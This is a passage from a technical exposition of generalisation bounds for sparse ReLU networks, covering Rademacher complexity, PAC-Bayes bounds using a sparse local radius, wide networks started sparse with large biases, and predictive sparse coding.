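where C is a universal constant. The input dimension can now enter only through R. It still does so on the Boolean cube, where every input has length √n.

The proof keeps the sum over the sets Iⱼ but replaces the count of half-spaces with a bound based on a ratio. For a single unit, this ratio is the size of its agreement with the signs divided by the square root of the number of examples that activate it. Let Q be the largest value of the ratio over all permitted weights and biases. For any signs, unit j then adds at most Q√|Iⱼ|, and the whole network adds at most Q√(skm). This holds even though the best network depends on the signs, because Q is a maximum taken after the signs are known. The remaining problem is to bound the average of Q for one unit, and it doesn't involve width or sparsity.

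The usual tool for this is a cover, a finite list of approximations such that every unit's outputs on the sample lie close to one of them. Li and colleagues begin with the weighted sums before the ReLU. To match every sum to within δ on every example, they need a list whose size has a logarithm of order (WR)² log(2m)/δ², plus a small term for the bias. The required size depends on the length of the weight vector but not on its number of entries.

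Subtracting δ from each of these approximate sums before applying the ReLU preserves the benefit of sparsity. A true sum of zero or less has an approximation of at most δ, so after the shift the output is exactly zero. On active examples the error can double to 2δ, so for a unit active on t examples the total Euclidean distance is at most 2δ√t. Without the shift, an example that should have output zero can get a small positive output, as when the true sum is −0.005 and the approximation is 0.005. Such errors can add up to a distance of δ√m over all m examples. With δ = 0.01 and a million examples, this distance can reach 10, while the shift limits it to 2 for a unit active on 10,000 of them.

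A unit can be active on t examples, for any t from 1 to m, and Q covers all these cases. Dividing each unit's outputs by √t cancels the √t in the error, so the same precision works for every t. Merging the covers for all values of t and both signs of the output makes the list at most 2m times as long.

A single chaining argument then bounds Q. Chaining approximates each unit's outputs coarsely, then refines the approximation in steps, halving the error each time and bounding how well the corrections can match the random signs. Halving the error halves the length of a correction but makes the logarithm of the cover's size four times as large. The best match among the corrections grows with the square root of that logarithm, so the two effects cancel and each step contributes about the same amount to the bound, of order WR√log(2m). A million examples require ten steps, and in general the number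 of steps is proportional to log m, so the bound on Q has a factor of (log m)^(3/2).

The version without logarithms is still open. Merging the covers contributes only a lower-order term, so reducing that term would not prove Conjecture 20. Li and colleagues suggest that a proof may have to estimate Q directly or use the fact that all s units must satisfy the sparsity limit together.

The constants are also large. The proof allows a value of about 217 for the constant in the bound that uses WR + B as its scale, and log^{3/2}(2m) is about 55 for a million examples. Their product is about 12,000, while sparsity gains a factor of 10 when s = 10,000 and k = 100. With these constants and a million examples, the sparse formula falls below the dense one only if s/k exceeds about 36 million. The theorem establishes how the number of examples needed grows with s and k, and the hundredfold difference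 in the example reflects those growth rates.

### Independent clusters of units

The bound cannot be improved for the class as a whole, except by constant and logarithmic factors. Li and colleagues show this by dividing the s units into s/k clusters of k identical units. Each cluster has its own direction, orthogonal to all the others, and the only possible inputs are the vectors of length R in these directions. Each input therefore activates only its own cluster. The output weights in a cluster share a sign, which can be chosen independently for each cluster, so the network can output either kWR or −kWR on each input, regardless of its outputs on the others.

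With s = 10,000 and k = 100, there are 100 clusters. A million examples spread evenly over the 100 inputs give 10,000 each, and among 10,000 random signs the majority outnumbers the minority by about 80 on average. If every cluster takes the majority sign of its input, the complexity is 100 × 80 × 100WR/1,000,000, or 0.8WR. The upper bound without its constant and logarithm is √(sk/m) × WR, or 1.0WR. The four-unit network in the first section is the same construction with four clusters of one unit each.

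The lower bound assumes at least s/k input dimensions, to make room for the directions. With at most s/k examples, each example can have its own cluster, and the network can match any signs at its full output of kWR. Proving that every learning algorithm needs many examples requires a separate argument, because a high complexity alone doesn't imply it.

Even with sparsity, therefore, the number of examples needed depends partly on width. A network with 100 clusters must learn 100 independent choices from the data, and each input gives information about only one of them. Expert models depend on total size in a similar way. Ghosh, Nguyen and Rinaldo (2026) prove in *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* that these models need more data as the number of experts K grows, even if each input uses only k of them.

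### Biases and the set of possible inputs

The clusters above need to be sparse only on a finite set of inputs. If the sparsity promise covers the entire ball of radius R and all biases are zero, at most 2k units can contribute to the output (see the first section). The complexity is then at most 4kWR/√m, which does not depend on s.

The proof works only if there is a pair of opposite points at which no contributing unit's weighted sum is zero. A finite set of inputs may have no such pair, even if it is symmetric. Adding the opposite of each input to the cluster construction changes nothing, because every cluster except one has a sum of zero on both members of each pair. A layer's width can therefore still matter after its biases are removed.

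If the inputs lie in a polytope, a shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, the number of contributing units is limited even with biases. A unit that is active anywhere in the polytope is also active at one of its corners, and at most k units are active at each corner, so there are at most k times as many contributing units as corners. An interval has two corners, so a network with a single input has at most 2k contributing units. This limit soon stops being useful in higher dimensions, because a cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners.

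On the ball, sufficiently large biases make the complexity depend on the width again. A unit with a weight vector of length W and a bias of (√3/2)WR, about 0.87WR, is active only on a spherical cap, a region near the surface of the ball within 30 degrees of the unit's direction. Caps whose directions are at least 60 degrees apart don't overlap, so Li and colleagues can place a cluster of k identical units on each cap and keep the network k-sparse at every point of the ball. Each unit outputs about 0.13WR at the centre of its cap, and the sign of each cluster can again be chosen freely. The complexity is again of order √(sk/m), but with a smaller constant.

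The caps don't need many dimensions, because randomly chosen directions are far enough apart once n reaches 16 log(2s/k). For 100 clusters, 85 dimensions are enough, and for 10,000 clusters, 159 are enough. With biases below 0.87WR, the same construction works with proportionally shorter weight vectors, and the lower bound shrinks in proportion to B. The true complexity for biases between zero and 0.87WR is unknown, and the proof gives no reason to think 0.87 is a sharp threshold.

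The table compares the cases for s = 10,000, k = 100 and WR = 1, leaving out constants and logarithms. The last column gives the number of examples needed to bring the complexity down to 1.

| Networks | Complexity | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, no biases | s/√m | 100 million |
| k-sparse on a suitable finite set, no biases | √(sk/m) | 1 million |
| k-sparse on the whole ball, no biases | k/√m | 10,000 |
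| k-sparse on the whole ball, biases up to 0.87 | √(sk/m) + kB/√m | 1.2 million |

Biases much larger than WR add little to this. No weighted sum on the ball can exceed WR, so a unit whose bias is above WR is never active. A unit whose bias is below −WR is always active, and the part of its bias beyond −WR only adds a constant to the output. At most k units can be active everywhere, so B has a factor of k in the upper bound of Li and colleagues. In the original bound, its factor was √(sk) or more, which is at least ten times as large in the example. Li and colleagues report that they found this treatment of biases, the results for the ball and the single chaining argument while revising the paper with help from OpenAI's Codex.

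Biases also set the level of sparsity in the very wide networks of Yang and colleagues. If every bias starts at b, the share of active units is of order e^(−b²/2), and this factor also appears in their bound on the Rademacher complexity after training. The leading term is

√(8e^(−b²/2) × yᵀH⁻¹y / m)

where y is the vector of training labels and H is a matrix that records, for each pair of examples, how similar they are and how often the same unit is active on both. Raising b seems to reduce this term. But when fewer units respond to each example, the entries of H shrink too. If its smallest eigenvalue also falls as e^(−b²/2), as their analysis assumes, yᵀH⁻¹y can grow by the inverse factor. In the worst case the two cancel and the leading term is no better than for b = 0.

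Sparsity did not improve accuracy in their experiment on handwritten digits either. Six-layer networks with 1,024 units per layer reached 97.9 per cent accuracy with biases starting at zero, 97.7 per cent with biases of −0.5 and 97.3 per cent with biases of −1. Biases are added to the weighted sum, so negative values make units less active. The negative biases increased sparsity with only a small loss of accuracy, which is useful if the aim is to save computation.

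### Raw and normalised outputs

The hundredfold difference between sparse and dense networks assumes that both have the same weight limits and that error is measured in the same units of output. But with WR = 1 and no biases, the largest possible output, k(WR + B), is 100 for the sparse network and 10,000 for the dense one. An error of 1 is therefore 1% of the sparse network's maximum output but only 0.01% of the dense network's.

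Dividing each class by its own largest output reverses the comparison. The dense complexity becomes s/(s√m) = 1/√m, and the sparse complexity becomes √(sk/m)/k = √(s/(km)), which is larger when k < s. The table gives both calculations for an error of ε, again omitting constants and logarithms.

| | Dense, 10,000 active | Sparse, 100 active |
|---|---|---|
| Largest output | 10,000 | 100 |
| Complexity, raw | 10,000/√m | 1,000/√m |
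| Examples, raw | 10⁸/ε² | 10⁶/ε² |
| Complexity, normalised | 1/√m | 10/√m |
| Examples, normalised | 1/ε² | 100/ε² |

With s/k = 100, the sparse network needs 100 times fewer examples in raw units but 100 times more in normalised units. Under squared loss, the ratio between the two raw bounds rises to (s/k)³, or a million, because the largest output multiplies the complexity.

Li and colleagues prove in their Theorem 14 that the best possible learner needs on the order of s/(kε²) examples, up to logarithmic factors, to reach an excess error of ε. The normalised requirement therefore reflects a real difficulty for learners. The theorem applies in the agnostic setting, with sparsity on the whole ball, biases between 0.87WR and WR, and labels of 1 or −1. The loss is ½(1 − y × prediction), with normalised predictions between −1 and 1.

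The proof of the lower bound uses the centres of the s/k caps as inputs. At each centre the label is almost a fair coin flip, and the learner has to detect whether it leans slightly towards 1 or −1. Detecting a lean of size ε takes about 1/ε² examples, and examples from one centre don't help at another. The bound holds for every learner, including randomised ones and those that output something other than a sparse network. For a dense network s/k is 1, so there is only one centre and about 1/ε² examples are needed. The theorem is again about growth rates, since the constant in its lower bound is only about 0.0002. It also doesn't settle the realisable case.

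The two calculations are consistent. Every sparse network belongs to the dense class with the same W and B, so in raw units the dense class cannot have the lower complexity. This no longer holds after normalisation, which divides the two classes by different numbers. Dividing the dense class by 10,000 leaves its sparse networks with outputs of at most 0.01, whereas the same networks have outputs of up to 1 in the normalised sparse class.

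The raw calculation applies when a learner has good reason to expect that a sparse network with known weight limits predicts the labels well. Searching only the sparse networks within those limits, rather than all networks within them, then lowers the bound on the number of examples needed by a factor of 100. Dividing every output by the same number doesn't change this factor. The reduction applies only if the learner uses the expected sparsity to narrow the search.

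The normalised calculation applies when choosing between two designs that must both produce outputs between −1 and 1. With 10,000 active units, each needs to contribute only 1/10,000. With 100, each must contribute 1/100, so the weight limit must be 100 times higher, and sparsity no longer saves examples. Excess error measures only the distance from the best network in the class, so it leaves out a disadvantage of the dense design. With such small weights, a dense network cannot output an independent 1 or −1 on each of 100 inputs at right angles to one another, as the sparse one can. The dense network needs fewer examples to get close to the best network in its class, but that network may fit worse than the best sparse one.

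Even the raw saving can shrink if the loss is bounded. Rademacher complexity grows with the range of the outputs, but Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022) point out in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* that this range may be irrelevant under a bounded loss, for example when only misclassifications count. A real-valued counterpart of the VC dimension then matters more, and it is at most of the order of the number of weights, up to logarithmic factors. For a loss between 0 and 1, this gives a second bound of order sn/ε², which holds for both dense and sparse networks. With s = 10,000 and n = 1,000, the second bound is 10⁷/ε², so the advantage of the sparse bound falls from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10. With n = 100, the advantage disappears.

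The same count of weights is lower than Awasthi and colleagues' figure of ksn/ε² whenever WR + B is at least 1. On the Boolean cube, R = √n, so the dimension-free bound becomes W²skn/ε², and the count of weights is no larger than this for any W of 1 or more. For bounded losses, these theorems therefore establish an improvement only for inputs with many dimensions and moderate norm.

The dense bound also depends on limiting each unit's weights separately, so that every added unit increases the total. Vardi and colleagues instead limit the Euclidean length of the output weights to a and the square root of the sum of all squared hidden weights to F. For ReLU networks without biases, (aFR/ε)² examples are then enough, up to logarithms, at any width and without sparsity. If all 10,000 units use their full allowance, aF equals sW and the bound again grows with s². A dense network with aF = 1,000W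 has the same bound as the sparse class in the example. Vardi and colleagues cite proofs that training such networks on the logistic loss with gradient methods favours solutions with small aF, so small values are also plausible in practice.

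## Guarantees that use the sparsity a trained network reaches

The bounds in the previous section apply only if at most k units are active on every possible input, which nobody can confirm from a sample of data. Two other analyses avoid this requirement. Muthukumar and Sulam (2023), in *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks*, measure how sparse a deep ReLU network is on its training examples and use that measurement in their bound. Yang and colleagues choose initial biases that keep a very wide network sparse throughout training. Both rely on the fact that a unit far enough below its threshold stays off when the weights change slightly.

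### The sparse local radius

Consider a hidden layer without biases, which Muthukumar and Sulam leave out for simplicity. Let A be the length of the layer's longest weight vector and R the largest possible length of an input. The depth of unit j on input x is

−⟨wⱼ, x⟩ / (AR)

A unit's depth lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the unit's weighted sum is below zero. Suppose six units have depths 0.30, 0.12, 0.05, 0.01, −0.20 and −0.40. The first four are off, but the fourth is barely off.

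The analysis treats k of the s units as active and requires the other s − k to be off. The sparse local radius is the smallest depth among the s − k deepest units, or zero if that depth is negative. In the example, the radius is 0.01 for k = 2, 0.05 for k = 3 and 0.12 for k = 4. Raising k increases the radius because units that are barely off are then counted as active.

If each weight vector moves by a distance of at most εA, each weighted sum changes by at most εAR and each depth by at most ε. With ε = 0.04, the three deepest units in the example must stay off, but the fourth could switch on. The layer is therefore stable at k = 3 but not at k = 2. An earlier bound by Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) grew with the inverse of the smallest distance between any unit's weighted sum and zero, so a single unit very close to zero could make the bound very large. Counting such units as active prevents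 this.

The radius grew out of research on inputs that an attacker has altered slightly. In *Adversarial Robustness of Sparse Local Lipschitz Predictors* (2023), the same two authors studied predictors whose sparsity pattern survives small changes to the input. The generalisation analysis needs both kinds of change, because altering the weights of one layer also alters the inputs of the next. If layer i's weights change by a relative amount εᵢ, the radius at layer ℓ must be at least

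γₗ = (1 + ε₁)(1 + ε₂) … (1 + εₗ) − 1

With changes of 1 per cent in every layer, the required radius is 0.01 at the first layer and about 0.105 at the tenth.

### Smaller weight matrices

Units that output zero both before and after the change affect neither version of the network. Only the k rows of the weight matrix that belong to active units matter, along with the k columns of the next layer's matrix that receive their outputs. The analysis can therefore replace each full matrix with whichever submatrix of that size can stretch a vector the most.

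Finding the worst submatrix exactly would mean checking every choice of rows and columns, so Muthukumar and Sulam use the upper limit A√(1 + μ). Here μ measures how much the weight vectors overlap, by adding up the inner products between one weight vector and the others in the submatrix and dividing by A². Since μ is at most k − 1, the matrix can stretch a vector by a factor of at most A√k. For a layer of 1,000 units with A = 1, this worst-case factor is about 32 if all units count as active and 10 if 100 do. Over three such layers, the factors multiply to about 32,000 and 1,000.

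Multiplying the layers' factors by R and by the length of the longest output weight vector gives a limit Z on the size of each network output. If every layer's radius is large enough, changing the weights moves each output by at most Zγ, where γ includes the change to the output layer.

### The three terms of the bound

A PAC-Bayes bound compares two probability distributions over networks, a prior and a posterior. The learner chooses the prior without using the training examples in the bound, but the posterior can depend on them. For a network drawn from the posterior, the expected error on new data exceeds the expected training error by at most about √(KL/(2m)), where m is the number of those examples and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the posterior is from the prior.

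Muthukumar and Sulam centre the posterior on the trained weights and add independent Gaussian noise to each weight. The resulting guarantee covers randomly perturbed copies of the network. To extend it to the trained network itself, they apply a method from Nagarajan and Kolter that requires the noise to have little effect on the network for most inputs. The stable inactive units help meet this requirement.

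For a classifier with L hidden layers, their Theorem 3 states that with probability at least 1 − δ

error on new data ≤ M + 2L × F + a term of order √(KL/m)

up to logarithms. M is the share of training examples on which the correct class's score fails to beat the runner-up's by at least 4Zγ. F is the share on which some layer's radius is below 3γₗ. If 5 per cent of the examples fail the radius test, the middle term adds 0.1 to the bound for one hidden layer and 0.3 for three.

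The thresholds 4Zγ and 3γₗ include a safety margin. A change of Zγ in each output can change the lead over the runner-up by 2Zγ, and the first threshold is twice that. The radius must be at least γₗ on fresh inputs, but the learner can only measure it on training examples. The proof therefore applies the same method to the radius, which the noise can shift by up to γₗ, and this raises the threshold from γₗ to 3γₗ. As a result, the bound does not have to assume sparsity in advance. Its value also depends on the trained network, whereas the bound of Li and colleagues is uniform over a fixed class.

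With a Gaussian prior, KL is the sum over layers of the squared distance between the trained weights and the prior's centre, divided by twice the noise variance. The noise in each layer has standard deviation

εₗAₗ / (4√(2D + log(2(L + 1)√m)))

where D is the effective width, the largest value over the hidden layers of

½(kₗ log sₗ + kₗ₋₁ log sₗ₋₁)

Here sₗ is the number of units in layer ℓ, and kₗ is the number that count as active. Treating fewer units as active lowers D and allows more noise, which reduces KL.

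The input layer counts in full (k₀ = s₀ = n), which weakens this effect in the first layer. For images of 784 pixels, the input contributes about 2,600 to D. A hidden layer of 100 units adds 230 if all count as active and 46 if only 20 do, so sparsity lowers D by only about 6 per cent. With 1,000 hidden units, treating 100 as active roughly halves D, from about 6,070 to 2,960.

The KL term is a sum over layers and, unlike many earlier bounds, doesn't grow exponentially with depth. Z and γ can grow exponentially, but they only affect M and F, which are fractions of examples and cannot exceed 1. A deep network can still fail most of the tests, which makes the bound vacuous.

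### Choosing the sparsity level

Lowering k reduces both Z and D, so more examples pass the margin test and KL falls, but it also requires more units to be far below zero, so more examples fail the radius test. At k = s, no unit has to be off and F is zero, which gives an improved form of an older bound that does not use sparsity.

Choosing ε involves a second trade-off. The table illustrates it for a network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units, with 55,000 examples and the same ε in both layers. The third column assumes an untrained layer with random weight vectors of equal length and an input of length R. The last column follows from the full version of the theorem, with the longest weight vector scaled to length 1.

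| ε | Depth needed | Random units at that depth | Lead needed over runner-up | Maximum first-layer distance from prior for a bound below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | almost none | 0.84Z | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 20% | 0.08Z | 0.025 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 47% | 0.008Z | 0.0025 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 50% | 0.0008Z | 0.00025 |

A small ε keeps nearly every inactive unit stable, but training can then hardly move the network from the prior's centre. Making ε large allows more movement but leaves few units deep enough below zero to count as inactive. Depths in a trained network can differ from those in the table, and training may push units further below zero.

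The learner may choose k and ε after training from a list of candidate values fixed in advance. The guarantee must then hold for every candidate at once, so δ is divided by the number of candidates. This loosens the bound only slightly, since a million candidates add only about 14 to a logarithm that the theorem divides by m.

Trying all of them would take far more computation, so Muthukumar and Sulam use a greedy search. For each example, it goes through the layers in order and finds the smallest k that passes the radius test. The learner can then use the largest of these values, which makes F zero, or a smaller one that lets a few examples fail.

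### Results on handwritten digits

Muthukumar and Sulam computed the bound for networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten-digit images. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 to 1,000 units and were trained on 20 to 100 per cent of 55,000 images, with another 5,000 held out. Training took 5,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent in batches of 100. Even the smallest network has about 79,000 weights, more than there are training images.

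They compared a prior centred on a network whose weights are all zero with one centred on a network they had first trained on 5 per cent of the training data, or about 2,750 images. The second prior is legitimate because the bound's error terms leave those images out. In both cases, a penalty during training kept the weights close to the prior's centre.

The bound was non-vacuous at width 100 with the partly trained prior. With the zero prior, it was close to 1, the error rate of a classifier that is always wrong. Muthukumar and Sulam describe the bounds for wider networks as "controlled" but claim a non-vacuous result only for width 100. They also computed bounds for networks with two hidden layers of 100 or 500 units each.

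With the zero prior, the full version of the theorem cannot give a value below 1 at any of these widths. The first layer's distance from the prior is at least the length of its longest weight vector, which is 1 after scaling. A value below 1 would therefore require ε₁ to be above 0.4, according to the last column of the table. But the lead over the runner-up cannot exceed 2Z, so γ must be below ½, which leaves less than 0.07 for ε₂. The output layer's share of the KL term then exceeds 1 alone.

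The non-vacuous result is weak evidence about sparsity. The prior came from a network already trained on thousands of digits, and the penalty kept the final network near it. The experiments don't include the same bound with k = s, which would show how much of the improvement came from sparsity. At width 100, the effective width suggests that sparsity contributed little through the noise level, although it can also help by lowering Z.

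The effective activity ratio measures stable sparsity more directly. It is the sum of kₗkₗ₋₁ over the layers divided by the sum of sₗsₗ₋₁, using the values of k from the greedy search. This gives the share of weights that still matter once the stable inactive units are removed. Wider networks had smaller ratios, especially for small ε, and Muthukumar and Sulam suggest that this is why their bounds don't grow much with width.

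The histograms of this ratio use ε = 0.0001. In the table, that value gives a bound below 1 only if the first layer ends up within 0.00025 of the prior's centre. Much of the sparsity in the histograms is therefore probably too fragile to contribute to the best bounds.

### Wide networks that start sparse

Yang and colleagues fix the output weights of their one-hidden-layer network at 1 or −1 and divide the sum by √s. The hidden weights start as independent standard Gaussian samples, and every bias starts at the same value b ≥ 0. Gradient descent on the squared loss then trains the hidden weights and biases.

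For an input of length 1, a unit's initial weighted sum follows a standard Gaussian distribution, and the unit is active if the sum is at least b. The initial share of active units is therefore 50 per cent for b = 0, 16 per cent for b = 1, 2.3 per cent for b = 2 and 0.13 per cent for b = 3. Yang and colleagues prove that the share stays at most of order e^(−b²/2) at every training step. The theorem holds for b up to √(½ log s). With a million units, this limit is about 2.6, at which about 0.4 per cent of the units are active at the start.

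The proof compares how far a unit's weights and bias move with how far the unit starts from its threshold. If they move by at most a combined distance r, the unit can switch on or off for a given input only if its weighted sum started within r of b. The chance of this is at most of order r × e^(−b²/2), because Gaussian numbers are rarer further from zero. Since r shrinks as 1/√s, hardly any units switch in a very wide network. The sparse local radius plays a similar role in the PAC-Bayes analysis, but the learner measures the distances instead of deriving them from the random starting weights, as this proof does.

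### The bias-generalised kernel

In the neural tangent kernel regime, the weights barely move during training, so the network's output changes almost linearly with them. Training then amounts to regression with a fixed kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs that depends on the initial weights and not on the labels. Each unit responds to nearly the same inputs after training as before, which limits what the result can explain.

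The kernel compares how two examples would change the weights. Both affect a unit's weights only if the unit is active on both. In the limit of infinite width, the similarity of inputs xᵢ and xⱼ is

H(i, j) = (⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩ + 1) × P(⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ b and ⟨w, xⱼ⟩ ≥ b)

where w is a random Gaussian vector. The 1 inside the bracket comes from training the biases. Setting b = 0 and keeping the biases fixed gives the usual kernel.

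A larger bias b lowers the ratio of the similarity between different inputs to an input's similarity to itself. For two inputs of length 1 at right angles, the similarity between them is 0.25 at b = 0, and each input's similarity to itself is 1. At b = 2 these values are about 0.0005 and 0.046, so the ratio falls from 25 per cent to about 1 per cent.

The smallest eigenvalue λ of H determines how fast training is guaranteed to reduce the loss. Each step multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηλ/4, where η is the step size. The theorem assumes that λ falls as e^(−b²/2), which by itself would slow training. But with few active units, the permitted step size grows as e^(b²/2), so the product ηλ doesn't depend on b. Sparse networks therefore have the same guaranteed convergence rate as dense ones, whereas an earlier analysis had suggested they were slower.

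In a small test with 128 hidden units, five inputs and a linear target, the training loss was falling at the same rate for all five starting biases by the end of training. In the six-layer digit networks from the previous section, the share of inactive units changed by at most 2.5 per cent during training for biases of 0 and −0.5, and by at most 10 per cent for −1. These networks needed an extra normalisation step after each ReLU because their activations otherwise shrank from layer to layer until training failed.

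The theorem requires far wider networks than those trained on digits. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the dependence on λ, its convergence guarantee needs at least m⁴e^(b²) hidden units, which is a trillion for m = 1,000 examples and b = 0. The digit results therefore show that similar behaviour can occur outside the theorem's conditions.

### What the large-bias bound gives

For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the prediction does, Yang and colleagues prove that the trained network's error on new data is at most

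√(32e^(−b²/2) × yᵀH⁻¹y / m) + a term of order 1/√m

up to logarithms, where y is the vector of training labels. The second term doesn't improve with b. The width must now grow at least as m⁶, or 10¹⁸ units for 1,000 examples. The proof also requires the units to start in pairs that cancel each other out, so that the network's initial output is zero.

As the previous section explained, the factor e^(−b²/2) can cancel against the smallest eigenvalue, and the bound can get worse as b rises. Suppose all inputs are orthogonal and half the labels are 1 and half −1. The first term is then 6.5 at b = 0 and 9.8 at b = 2. Both values are vacuous, as expected for inputs that have nothing in common. The term increases because e^(−b²/2) overstates the share of active units, while λ falls with the true share.

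Yang and colleagues also look for conditions under which the smallest eigenvalue doesn't depend on the number of examples. Suppose every two inputs are at least a distance t apart, and each is at least t from the other's negative. Previous lower limits on the eigenvalue were of order t/m². When b = 0 and t is small, their limit is about t/(2π), but it only applies to vectors in a restricted region, which includes all vectors without negative entries. They propose adding a constant to the labels to move y into this region, but acknowledge that nobody does this in practice.

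This last step works only if the vector H⁻¹y lies in the region, and positive labels don't ensure that. If two inputs are nearly identical but have very different positive labels, H⁻¹y can have large entries of opposite sign that place it outside. The improved eigenvalue therefore doesn't guarantee a better generalisation bound for shifted labels.

### Assumptions about depth, data and training

The two analyses apply to different networks and treat training differently.

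| | PAC-Bayes bound | Large-bias bound |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | Any number of hidden layers, no biases | One hidden layer with trainable biases |
| Width | Any | At least of order m⁶ |
| Data | Inputs of limited length, any distribution | Inputs of length at most 1, limited labels, and a kernel matrix whose smallest eigenvalue is very likely above a positive constant |
| Training | Any method | Gradient descent on squared loss with a limited step size |
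| Source of sparsity | Measured on the training examples | Set by the initial biases |

The PAC-Bayes bound makes weaker assumptions than the large-bias analysis, and it could in principle be tighter for a network that becomes sparse during training. It doesn't explain why a network would become sparse, and it is looser for a network that isn't stably sparse. The large-bias analysis predicts the level of sparsity, but only because the designer chooses that level. Both analyses cover fully connected ReLU networks, so neither applies directly to transformers.

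A later thesis, *From Parsimony To Local Sensitivity* (Muthukumar, 2025), broadens the first approach. It treats sensitivity, the rate at which a model's output changes with its inputs or weights, as the quantity underlying both generalisation and robustness to attack. Muthukumar argues that measuring sensitivity locally, on the data at hand, describes a model's complexity better than a single worst-case value does. Low sensitivity to weight changes, also known as flatness, is one proposed explanation of why sparsity emerges.

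Nong and Ledent also adapt their guarantee to the trained network, but for sparse weights. Their bound for deep networks allows weights that are small but not exactly zero, and it measures each layer with a quasi-norm whose order p can differ between layers. The learner can choose these orders after training to get the tightest bound. The activation functions only have to map zero to zero and limit how fast their output changes, so units that stay off do not tighten the bound.

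## Sparse codes over a learned dictionary

A ReLU layer computes each unit's output separately, whereas sparse coding computes all the outputs together by solving, for each input, an optimisation problem that favours solutions with few nonzero values. Mehta and Gray (2013), in *Sparsity-Based Generalization Bounds for Predictive Sparse Coding*, proved the first generalisation bounds for predictors trained on such codes. Like the sparse local radius in the previous section, the bounds' conditions depend on how sparse the trained model is on its training examples and how far its inactive units are from switching on.

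### Writing an input as a few atoms

A dictionary D is a list of s vectors D₁, …, Dₛ, known as atoms, each with n entries and length at most 1. The code of an input x is the vector z of s coefficients that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here Dz is the combination z₁D₁ + … + zₛDₛ, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and λ sets how strongly the objective penalises that sum. Statisticians call this problem the lasso. The residual, x − Dz, is the part of the input that the code leaves out. At the solution, every atom with a nonzero coefficient has an inner product of exactly λ or −λ with the residual. All other atoms have inner products between those two values, and their coefficients are exactly zero.

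The table shows an example with three atoms, λ = 0.2 and the input (0.9, 0.05). The code uses only the first atom, which leaves the residual (0.2, 0.05). The last column gives the outputs of a ReLU layer that has the atoms as its weight vectors and a bias of 0.2 on each unit.

| Atom | Inner product with input | Inner product with residual | Coefficient | ReLU output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
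| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.38 |

The ReLU layer activates the third unit because its atom resembles the input. Sparse coding leaves it off because the first atom already accounts for most of that resemblance. (Sparse autoencoders, which researchers apply to language models, replace the optimisation with a single pass through a trained encoder.)

A linear predictor then outputs ⟨w, z⟩, where the weight vector w has length at most r. Reconstructive sparse coding trains the dictionary D to reproduce the inputs. Predictive sparse coding trains D and w together to predict labels, so it can place more atoms where prediction is difficult.

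### What happens when two atoms are nearly parallel

The usual approach, as in the proof by Li and colleagues, is to approximate every possible dictionary by one on a finite list. This works only if similar dictionaries lead to similar predictions. Moving a ReLU unit's weight vector by ε changes its output by at most ε times the norm of the input, but there is no such general limit on how much a sparse code changes when its dictionary changes.

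Suppose the input and two atoms all have length 1, the atoms are 0.02 radians (slightly more than one degree) apart, and λ is again 0.2. If the first atom points along the input, the code is (0.8, 0). Turning both atoms by 0.01 radians puts the input midway between them, and the code becomes (0.4, 0.4). Turning them another 0.01 radians aligns the second atom with the input, and the code becomes (0, 0.8). A predictor with w = (1, −1) outputs 0.8, 0 and −0.8 on these three codes, so turning the atoms by only 0.02 radians changes the output by 1.6.

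The reconstruction Dz stays at about 0.8 times the input throughout. This is why bounds for reconstructive sparse coding don't require stable codes. Maurer and Pontil proved a bound of order s/√m in 2010. *Dimensionality-Dependent Generalization Bounds for k-Dimensional Coding Schemes* (2016) gave a tighter one, illustrated with 50 atoms in 100 dimensions.

### Incoherence and margin

Mehta and Gray use two quantities to exclude unstable codes. One is the incoherence μₖ(D), which measures how close any k atoms come to being redundant. It is the smallest squared length of any vector that k atoms can produce with coefficients whose squares add up to 1. For two atoms of length 1 with inner product c, it is 1 − |c|. The closest pair in the table has c = 0.8, so μ₂ = 0.2, while the nearly parallel pair has μ₂ = 0.0002.

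The margin measures how far unused atoms are from entering the code. An atom's gap is λ minus the absolute value of its inner product with the residual. The k-margin on an input is the smallest gap left after excluding the k atoms with the smallest gaps. In the table, the gaps are 0, 0.15 and 0.04, so the margin is 0.04 for k = 1 and 0.15 for k = 2. As with the sparse local radius, counting a nearly active atom as active increases the margin.

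A longer version of the work, Mehta and Gray (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding*, gives the stability theorem in full. Let τ be the k-margin and ε the distance the dictionary moves, measured as the most it can change Dz for a z of length 1. If ε is at most τ²λ/43 and both dictionaries have incoherence at least μ, the s − k atoms behind the margin stay off and the code moves by at most

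3ε√k / (λμ)

The nearly parallel pair does badly for either choice of k. With k = 1, the margin is only 0.00004 when the first atom is aligned with the input, so the theorem permits almost no movement. With k = 2, both atoms count as active, but the low incoherence lets the code move about 100,000 times as far as the dictionary. (In the example it moves about 40 times as far.)

One remedy is to add a small squared penalty, ½λ₂‖z‖², to the coding problem. The penalty favours splitting the coefficient between similar atoms over switching from one to the other. According to Mehta and Gray, the proof is then simpler and doesn't require measuring the margin, and λ₂ replaces the incoherence in the bound.

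### The rate and the role of sparsity

For a loss between 0 and 1 that changes no faster than the prediction does, the generalisation gap is at most of order

√(ns log m / m) + (ns/m) log(1/(τ²λ)) + r√k / (mλμₖ(D))

leaving out the term for δ and some smaller logarithms. The bound holds for every k and every predictor whose codes have at most k nonzero coefficients on the training examples. Here τ is the smallest k-margin on those examples, and m must be larger than 387/(τ²λ).

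Each term comes from a step in the proof. A dictionary has ns entries, so a list with spacing 1/m needs about m^(ns) members, and the logarithm of that number appears in the first term. The middle term covers fresh examples whose margin is less than a third of the training set's margin. A second sample of m examples contains at most about ns log(1/(τ²λ)) of these, and each can change the total loss by at most 1. The last term is the error from replacing the trained dictionary with its nearest neighbour on the list, a step that uses the stability theorem.

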